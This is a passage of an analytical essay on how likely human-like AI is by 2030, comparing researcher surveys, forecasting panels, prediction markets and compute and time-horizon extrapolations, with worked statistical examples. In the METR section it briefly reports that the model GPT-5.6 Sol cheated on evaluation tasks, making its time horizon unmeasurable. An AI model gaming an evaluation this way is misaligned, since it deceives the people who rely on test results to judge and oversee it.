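Adamczewski found that this rule sometimes fits two of the points exactly and the third poorly. One respondent had given a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The squared error is only about 0.01, but the curve removed almost all of the 1 in 10 chance the respondent had left for it taking longer. The odds went from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1. For another respondent, the odds were off by a factor of 13 at the 10 percent point, which is the end of the curve that matters for 2030.

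He recommends grading the fit by log loss instead, which for each point is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Squared error penalizes a fitted curve equally for turning 90 percent into 99.98 percent and for turning 50 percent into 59.98 percent. Log loss penalizes the first error about 26 times as much as the second, after subtracting the loss that even a perfect fit would have. It is better still to replace the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, as Adamczewski does in his final version.

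The bad fits misrepresent some respondents' answers, but they barely change the combined forecast because it covers many hundreds of people. The next step affects the dates far more.

### Combining the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, one can read off everyone's probability for a given year and combine those probabilities into one. AI Impacts takes the mean, while Adamczewski takes the median, which is lower for dates as near as 2030.

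For 10 years ahead, the mean chance of HLMI was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. The mean is higher because a minority expects HLMI soon. At least 15 percent of respondents said 0, but at least 15 percent said 50 percent or more, and this second group alone contributes at least 0.15 × 50, or 7.5, of the 18.3 points. The median would still be 10 percent if they had all answered 99 percent.

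For distant years the pattern reverses, because most respondents think HLMI is likely and a minority of sceptics pulls the mean below the median. The answers about FAOL are more extreme. For 2080 and 2100 they cluster near 0 and near 100 percent, so any single number for the group is far from most respondents' answers.

Some statisticians prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. Adamczewski illustrates it with two forecasters, one at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent. The arithmetic mean is (1 + 10) ÷ 2, or 5.5 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, one proceeds as follows:

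- Convert each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p). This gives 1/99, or 0.0101, and 1/9, or 0.1111.
- Multiply the odds and take the square root, because there are two forecasters. The result is about 0.0335.
- Convert back to a probability, 0.0335 ÷ 1.0335, or about 3.2 percent.

If the first forecaster's estimate drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean falls only slightly, to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0 percent. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an improvement if the first forecaster has good grounds for saying 0.1 percent, but not if they are just overconfident.

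The method breaks down on the AI Impacts data because a single answer of 0 percent makes the whole group's result 0. Replacing very low answers with a minimum avoids this, but the result then depends largely on the minimum the analyst chooses. If one forecaster says 0 percent and another says 10, a minimum of 1 percent gives 3.2 percent, while a minimum of 0.1 percent gives 1.0. Adamczewski calculates that AI Impacts' ordinary mean roughly matches a geometric mean that ignores everything more extreme than 10 or 90 percent. He finds that odd because the survey explicitly asks people when they would give 10 and 90 percent.

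Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly, as the mean of 457,000 years in the table above shows. The median avoids this problem and gives the same curve whether one takes it across years or across probabilities.

Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses the median and pools the answers about tasks and occupations. This is how it compares with the results of AI Impacts' method:

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
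| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the occupation forecast reaches 50 percent in 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the published paper.)

A 20 percent chance of full automation was therefore 8, 25 or 28 years away at the time of the survey, depending on the question and the method. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling the two questions, as his version does, is an improvement, but very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

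The mean is useful because a reader who had no idea which respondents to trust, and so gave each an equal chance of being right, would arrive at the mean of their probabilities. The median is also worth knowing because it shows what a typical researcher thinks, but answers vary widely on either side of it. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

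### What the answers imply for 2030

AI Impacts didn't ask about 2030, but one can estimate the figure by drawing straight lines between the points for 2023. For respondents who gave probabilities, the line starts at zero in October 2023.

| 2023 answers | Nearest points | Rough chance by the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks, both formats, mean | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031 | 18% |
| Tasks, people who supplied dates, median | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 | 16% |
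| Tasks, people who supplied probabilities, mean | 18.3% in 10 years | 13% |
| Tasks, people who supplied probabilities, median | 10% in 10 years | 7% |
| Occupations, both formats, mean | 10% by 2037 | Below 10% |
| Occupations, people who supplied probabilities, mean | 6% in 10 years | 4% |
| Occupations, people who supplied probabilities, median | 0% in 10 years | 0% |

None of these reaches 25 percent by 2030. The claim that AI researchers give human-like AI a 25 percent chance by 2030 slightly overstates even the most favourable version of the 2023 data, which reaches 25 percent around 2033 or 2034.

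The 2024 round probably raised the chance of HLMI by the end of 2030 a little. Its 50 percent date for HLMI was five years earlier than the previous round's, but the early dates in the forecast tend to move less than the 50 percent date. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50 percent date moved 13 years earlier, while the 10 percent date moved only two, from 2029 to 2027. If the early dates moved by one or two years again, the chance of HLMI by the end of 2030 would be about 20 to 22 percent. The chance of FAOL, which has a 50 percent date of 2098, would probably still be below 10 percent.

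All these figures are for milestones that include physical work, so the same researchers might well give a higher chance that AI could do most office jobs by 2030.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Because 85 or 90 percent of invited researchers did not reply, those who did may be unusual. People who are excited or frightened about AI may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. AI Impacts says that a response rate of about 10 percent is normal for a mailing list this long, and that a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4 percent. That is a fair defence of how the survey was run, but a sample can still be biased when the response rate is normal.

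A better defence of the survey is that people knew little about its content when they were invited. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one finished the survey. So if opinions affected who took part, they mostly did so before people saw the questions.

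AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Most groups had responded at similar rates, with two exceptions:

- Women were about 66 percent as likely to take part as the average invitee, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten invitees was a woman. Even if women's average probability for some event differed from men's by 10 percentage points, their low response rate would shift the overall mean by only about a third of a point.
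- People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to take part, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did. Correcting for this would make the forecast slightly earlier.

These checks can detect bias by sex or country but not bias by opinion within a group. Public criticism of the survey, such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, has focused on the finding that the median researcher gives a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts tested that finding for bias by opinion by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, and who therefore had no strong reason to seek out the survey. Their median was also 5 percent. The FAQ doesn't give the same breakdown for dates.

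Suppose half of all AI researchers give HLMI by 2030 a 30 percent chance and the other half give it 5 percent, so the true mean is 17.5 percent. If the first half were twice as likely to reply, the survey would show about 21.7 percent. A bias that strong would be surprising given such a vague invitation, and it would still change the result less than the choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

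Selection also occurs before the survey, when people choose their field. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who think AI is a dead end are less likely to build a career in it and publish at its conferences. Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot correct for this, because both groups chose to work on AI.

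The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, according to AI Impacts (cited in Portfolio), because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. This probably makes the forecasts later than they would otherwise be. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which 91 percent of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

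Those figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, and they compare Anthropic's staff with the public rather than with academic researchers. Still, the difference is so large that the staff also very likely expect human-like AI sooner than the average conference author does. Inviting more of them wouldn't change AI Impacts' figures much, because there are few of them. If they made up 5 percent of the field and gave a 60 percent chance while everyone else averaged 17 percent, including them fully would raise the mean to about 19 percent. It is harder to decide whether their opinions deserve more weight. They see new models months before the public does, but they also chose to work at a company whose plans assume rapid progress, and many of them will be richer if it happens.

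Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might be bad at forecasting. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. AI Impacts adds that the answers vary so widely that most must be quite far off, though the combined forecast could still be good. It defends the survey by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It asks readers to treat the results as rough estimates. That seems right, and it means that the difference between, say, 18 and 25 percent should not be given much weight.

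Expertise in AI seems to have helped forecasters lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions.

The age of the data is a more serious weakness. The latest answers are from December 2024, two years ago, before any of the models released in 2025 or 2026. Respondents were also forecasting six years ahead to 2030, and only about four of those years remain. In the last two rounds the HLMI date moved earlier by more than the time that had passed. It may have done so again, but the past trend is weak evidence of that, because researchers who could see that their forecasts were going to move earlier should have moved them already.

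The news site Cybernews ran a small, more recent poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, questioning 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years. In total, 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would exist by late 2031.

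This figure is much higher than any in AI Impacts' data, but it is a share of votes, not a probability. The poll also defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. That definition leaves out physical work and cost, and it doesn't require the system to do every task. With only 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

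Some of the answers also seem to conflict. Of the respondents, 52.4 percent thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet all but 34 percent thought that AGI would arrive within five years or already had. So at least 18 percent must believe both. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has happened. But AI Impacts found similar tensions with a sample fifteen times as large, and because Cybernews worded each question only one way, its poll can't show how many respondents would have answered differently with other wording.

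## What do forecasting panels and prediction markets say?

Forecasting panels ask selected people for probabilities and often reward them for accuracy. Prediction markets let people bet against one another, and the price of a bet gives a rough probability. Their estimates for AGI by the end of 2030 range from 1 percent, from superforecasters in 2022, to just over 50 percent, from the Metaculus crowd in mid-2026. The forecasts' different dates explain only part of that range. In spring 2026, experts on the LEAP panel put the probability at roughly 7 percent, while traders on the betting exchange Kalshi gave a 44 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030.

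### Two groups of superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Participants could win prizes for their written arguments. On long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the results on AI.

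One question concerned an odd event: Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had helped run the 2012–2013 expert survey, affirming that AGI exists. These were the median answers:

| | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The 2030 figures are the same among the participants who later answered a follow-up survey.

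Relying on Bostrom's word saves the organisers from writing a test for AGI. But he has to be paying attention and willing to commit himself, which could easily take a year after a system appears. He might also say yes to something that most people wouldn't call AGI. He was born in 1973, so people who gave 75 percent or more for 2100 were presumably estimating whether AGI would exist by then, rather than whether he would confirm it. A bigger problem is that the sample included only five AI experts, so their median of 9 percent is one person's answer.

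The superforecasters also gave low odds on a second question, which suggests that Bostrom wasn't the main reason for their low number on the first. The second question was when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests, much like the stronger Metaculus question but without the robot. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and they gave a 5 percent chance by 2035, so their estimate for 2030 must have been below 5 percent. The experts' median was 2046, with a 5 percent chance by 2029.

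Answers to the follow-up survey suggest that many participants had no settled view. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070. Despite the later date, this is lower than the tournament's 20.5 percent for Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. Part of the mismatch may be due to the survey's stricter definition, which required AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that changes the world about as much. The survey's 78 superforecasters also included many who had skipped the tournament's AGI question and may have been less interested in AI.

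The answers about economic growth are harder to excuse. The median superforecaster gave a 3 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. When the same event was called "transformative AI", the forecast was 3.8 percent by 2070, even though an event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100.

Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, gave a 31 percent chance of AGI by 2030 in January 2023, less than three months after the tournament closed. 80,000 Hours quotes the forecast as about 28 percent. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5 percent who can consult experts. That doesn't sound much easier than the tournament's second question, so the difference in definitions can't explain much of the gap between Samotsvety's 31 percent and the tournament's figure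 of less than 5 percent.

ChatGPT's release probably explains some of the gap. The rest may come from differences between the forecasters. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely than most of the tournament's superforecasters. As 80,000 Hours points out, they were also more likely to have joined because they already thought AI was very important. It is hard to tell how much of their higher estimate came from knowledge and how much from this selection.

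Samotsvety's 31 percent is the panel figure closest to a 25 percent chance by 2030, but the forecast is almost four years old and predates GPT-4.

### LEAP's experts

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its panel every month for three years. Its experts are more varied than the AI researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys. According to LEAP (2025), the 277 experts in the second wave were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The wave also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

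In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that it would happen and, on the assumption that it did, 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

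The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives an expert median of 2050, but that date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the original probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 percent by 0.8 gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057 or 2058.

LEAP didn't publish a figure for 2030. If the conditional probability rises in a straight line from zero in May 2026 to 25 percent at the end of 2039, it reaches about 8.5 percent by the end of 2030. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about 7 percent. The real curve may well start more slowly, which would make the figure lower.

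Multiplying medians that may belong to different experts can go badly wrong, as it does for this invented panel of three people:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039 overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Cara | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 9.5% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 20 percent, but the median of the three people's overall forecasts is 9.5 percent. The real error is probably smaller, because people who think AGI is likely this century usually expect it sooner too. If the experts were in the same order on both steps, the same person would be in the middle each time, and multiplying the medians would give exactly the median overall forecast.

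In 2022, superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than experts', but on LEAP it is three years earlier. The median superforecaster also expects that by 2028 AI will complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expects this by 2030. Surprisingly fast recent progress may be one reason for the shift. In LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, AI was already beating most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

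The experts' other answers make 20 percent by 2039 look a little low. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. The two numbers may not conflict, because an average can be well above a median if a minority expects enormous change. AI could also transform society without meeting LEAP's demanding definition of AGI.

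Settling the question by a panel vote makes it possible to score the forecasts, and avoids a test that a system might pass on a technicality. But the vote could lag behind the technology. A system might meet the definition in 2035 while panelists argued until 2038 about whether it beat top professionals in every office occupation. And LEAP's planned three years end in 2028, so the institute would have to bring the panel back to hold a vote in 2039.

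### A 23 percent share reported as a 23 percent chance

LEAP's best-known figure for 2030 comes from its first wave, in which experts considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops cures for cancer on its own. On average, the experts expected 23 percent of the panel to choose this scenario as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030.

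The institute's white paper reported this as the average expert giving a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Its launch post went further and left out the qualification about the closest match. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in November 2025. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the institute had mixed up three questions:

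- How likely is rapid progress? The main text of the white paper implied that the institute had asked this.
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? A footnote described the question this way.
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? The survey actually asked this.

An expert who gives rapid progress only a 16 percent chance could still answer 23 to the third question. For example, they might expect 90 percent of the panel to say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10 percent to say it otherwise. The share they expect on average is then 0.16 × 90 + 0.84 × 10, or about 23 percent.

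Other beliefs about the panel lead from the same answer to very different probabilities:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Chance of rapid progress that gives an expected share of 23% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Only an expert who trusted the panel completely could use the two numbers interchangeably.

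Even the expected share is the right answer only under some scoring rules. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average across possible worlds. If it used the plain distance between the forecast and the result, the expert with the 16 percent belief should answer 10, the share in the more likely world. As titotal says, few people would probably work this out in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and didn't end with a reminder of what to forecast. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

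The institute changed the wording within weeks. The white paper now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

Ezra Karger of the institute thought the critics were making too much of the mistake. He told titotal that it did not greatly affect the results, and that each of the report's five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it. He also defended asking panelists to predict the panel's answers. A panelist who would say "rapid" whatever happened could still usefully forecast what the others would say, he argued, and the institute could reward that forecast for accuracy.

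titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, but considered the question one of its most important. Only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the launch post had cited this one twice. In titotal's view, the institute should have asked for the probability of rapid progress directly and then added a second question that it could score. That would have been better. Karger's defence explains why a question about the panel is useful, but it doesn't turn the answer into a probability of rapid progress.

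Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one has household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Bouchard thought that much progress very unlikely, but panelists had no option for less. If they saw the slow scenario as the cautious baseline, the faster ones may have seemed more plausible to them, and correcting the label on the 23 percent doesn't remove that possible bias.

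LEAP's later AGI question asks for the chance of a majority vote, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. Its answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will vote. In one of titotal's examples, someone gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" 90 percent of the time if progress is rapid and 20 percent if it isn't. They should therefore give a 36 percent chance that the panel chooses "rapid".

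### The Metaculus crowd

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Users compete for points and a public track record rather than money, and they can change their forecasts as often as they like. On a question about a date, each user submits a curve showing when they think the event will happen. The site combines these into one forecast, giving more weight to recent entries.

In mid-2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the stronger AGI question together gave a 25 percent chance by March 2028, 50 percent by 8 November 2030 and 75 percent by October 2036. That implies about a 51 percent chance by the end of 2030, up from roughly 31 percent in February. For the weaker question, the median date in mid-2026 was 3 September 2027.

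A jump of 20 percentage points in a few months is large for a forecast about the next four years, but Metaculus users have made larger changes before. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the crowd's date for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Events may have justified some of these changes, but anyone quoting a forecast that moves this much should include the month it was made.

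The site's forecasts also don't fit together well. A third question is how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median answer in mid-2026 was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the crowd expects the first "general" AI. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. The stronger AGI question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so someone could conceivably expect superintelligence first. More likely, different people answered different questions without comparing their answers.

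Metaculus dates AGI to when the qualifying system and its capabilities were first described publicly, even if judges decide later that it meets the criteria. This avoids the lag in LEAP's panel vote, but a deadline could pass before anyone knows whether the event happened in time.

80,000 Hours suspects that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus, like Samotsvety's members, are unusually interested in AI. Combining forecasts from 1,900 people smooths out individual mistakes but doesn't correct a bias that most of them share.

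### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet real money on whether an event will happen. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, while a "No" share does the reverse. If one person offers 44 cents for Yes and another offers 56 cents for No, the exchange can match them and hold the dollar until the outcome is known. The price of a Yes share is usually read as a probability. In May 2026, Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* described a price of 14 cents as a 14 percent chance.

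Kalshi's main AGI contract is also about OpenAI. It pays if the company announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline. Around April 2026 the prices implied 15 percent before 2027, 26 percent before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030, as listed by Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*

These prices imply a fairly steady hazard rate, the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If OpenAI made no announcement by the end of 2026, the chance of one in 2027 would be (26 − 15) ÷ 85, or 13 percent. For 2028 and 2029 together it would be (44 − 26) ÷ 74, or 24 percent, which is also about 13 percent a year. "Before 2030" excludes 2030, so adding another year at the same rate gives about 51 percent by the end of 2030.

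That matches the Metaculus figure, but the two forecasts are about different events. OpenAI could announce AGI under a definition that nobody else accepts, and it has commercial reasons to do so. If Google or Anthropic built AGI first, the contract would pay nothing unless OpenAI also announced AGI in time. Manifold, which uses play money, has a market on AGI itself. In late 2025, its traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2036 as before, according to The Information.

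### Why a price can differ from a probability

Even for the exact event in the contract, a price is only a rough guide to what traders believe. Buying both sides usually costs more than a dollar. In about March 2026, Octagon AI listed these prices for the Kalshi contract:

| OpenAI announces AGI | Yes | No | Credences at which neither is worth buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2027 | 16¢ | 85¢ | 15–16% |
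| Before 2028 | 28¢ | 73¢ | 27–28% |
| Before 2030 | 48¢ | 57¢ | 43–48% |

Someone who gives an announcement before 2030 a 45 percent chance values Yes at 45 cents and No at 55 cents, so both are too expensive. Octagon AI gives the implied probability as 48 percent, which is the top of the range. Polymarket seems to display the middle instead. For example, its market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 18 percent for one outcome when Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85 cents, which implies a range of 15 to 21 percent.

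Fees widen the range further. If an exchange charged 2 cents a share, a trader buying Yes at 44 cents would expect a profit only if they thought the probability was above 46 percent.

Long deadlines are another problem because bettors can't use their money until the market resolves. Suppose a No share for the 2030 deadline costs 56 cents in April 2026, and a trader could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A dollar paid at the end of 2029 is then worth about 86.5 cents in April 2026. The trader should buy No only if they think the chance of no announcement is above about 65 percent (56 ÷ 86.5). So the Yes price could stay at 44 cents even if every trader put the chance of an announcement at 36 percent.

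The distortion is worse for unlikely events. If Yes costs 5 cents, someone certain that Yes will lose can buy No for 95 cents and make 5 cents over nearly four years. That is a return of about 1.4 percent a year, and a savings account might pay more. Traders can sell early, but only at the price others offer. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on open bets. Without that interest, the price of an unlikely event several years away will tend to imply a higher probability than traders believe.

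Prices are also less reliable when few people trade. Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation had attracted about $319,000 in total, with only about $12,000 on the lowest range. Buying one Yes share in each of the seven valuation ranges would have cost $1.115, though at most one share could pay out, for $1. An expert who spots a wrong price in a market this small can't earn much by correcting it, while one enthusiastic bettor can move the price a lot. Some AI markets are much larger. The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model came to nearly $10 million in late 2025.

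Finally, traders have to guess how the exchange will interpret its rules. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complained in November 2026 that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The OpenAI contracts are easy to argue about. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, a Yes holder could point out that he was the company's president and was speaking at its own press briefing, while a No holder could reply that the launch materials made no such claim. Polymarket's rules leave room for both arguments because they accept information from an "official representative" of OpenAI as well as a consensus of credible reporting. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could sensibly have bought Yes that summer if they expected an executive to make such a claim and the exchange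 to count it.

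## Where do the figures from models and prominent individuals come from?

Some forecasters use the history of AI research, the available computing power, or the tasks AI can already do to calculate when human-like AI might arrive. Their estimates range from about a 1 percent chance by the end of 2030 to roughly even odds before 2028. Company leaders and well-known writers usually explain less about how they reached their figures. Several of them rely on the same evidence as the calculations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

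### Counting the years without success

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed as little as possible in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagined somebody who knows that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success but has no idea how close they are. He treated each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success, so each failure slightly lowers the estimated chance for the next year.

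If the chance in the first year was 1 in m, and n years have passed without success, Davidson's rule gives the next k years a chance of

k ÷ (m + n + k − 1).

The difficult part is choosing m. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research programmes had achieved their aims and chose about 300, though he thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable. By the end of 2026, researchers will have gone 71 years without success, though Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang would disagree. With m at 300, the rule gives 4 ÷ 374, or 1.1 percent, for the four years to the end of 2030. It gives 2.3 percent if m is 100 and 0.4 percent if m is 1,000.

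Counting years treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2026. Davidson therefore also tried counting researchers' time and computing power. Both have grown so fast that these counts place a large share of the trials in recent years, which raises the estimated chance of success soon. His overall estimate was 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

Davidson's method does not take into account what current AI systems can do. He meant its 8 percent estimate as a starting point to adjust with evidence about AI itself. Quoting it as a current forecast leaves out that adjustment.

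### Comparing computers with brains

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague, used more evidence in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it.

Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A person reaches the age of about 30 in 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations. Evolution took about 10⁴¹, counting the activity of every animal's nervous system since such systems first appeared. Between these two figures, Cotra placed several estimates for training a neural network of roughly brain-like size, and she gave these most of the weight. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount a company might spend, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

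The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets, which is a matter of judgement. According to the research institute Epoch AI, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times as many as a human upbringing. GPT-4 wasn't transformative AI, which fits Cotra's decision to give the human-lifetime anchor only 5 percent weight.

In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, partly because she had lowered the bar. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it could help build the rest.

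### Measuring how long a task AI can do

Cotra has since joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve amounts to

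chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its results vary from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

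The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023.

Cotra's forecasts have lagged behind this trend. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a model with a horizon of about 12 hours had appeared within weeks, and that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

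The measurements have also become less precise. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 17.4 hours in April 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR couldn't produce a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

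### A worked example

To extrapolate the trend, one needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a required task length. Metavert gives METR's doubling time, as of October 2026, as 129 days. Start from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in early April 2026, and suppose that human-like AI must be able to complete software projects that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

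log₂(2,000 ÷ 17.4) = 6.84.

At 129 days each, they take 883 days, so the horizon reaches a working year in September 2028.

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can assign probabilities to several possible values of each. The table shows the arrival dates, with invented probabilities in brackets. The 197-day doubling time is METR's figure for the whole period since 2019, and 365 days represents a marked slowdown.

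| Doubling time | One working month, 167 hours (20%) | One working year, 2,000 hours (40%) | Ten working years, 20,000 hours (40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 129 days (40%) | June 2027 | September 2028 | November 2029 |
| 197 days (35%) | January 2028 | December 2029 | October 2031 |
| 365 days (25%) | July 2029 | February 2033 | June 2036 |

All the dates in the top row fall before the end of 2030, as do two in the middle row and one in the bottom row. If the inputs are independent, the chance of arrival by then is 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 66 percent. The starting horizon is also uncertain, and giving 8.5 hours a 25 percent chance, 17.4 hours 50 percent and 55.1 hours 25 percent raises the total to about 70 percent. The increase comes only from the combination of a ten-year task and a 197-day doubling time, which gives a date before the deadline if the starting horizon was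 55.1 hours.

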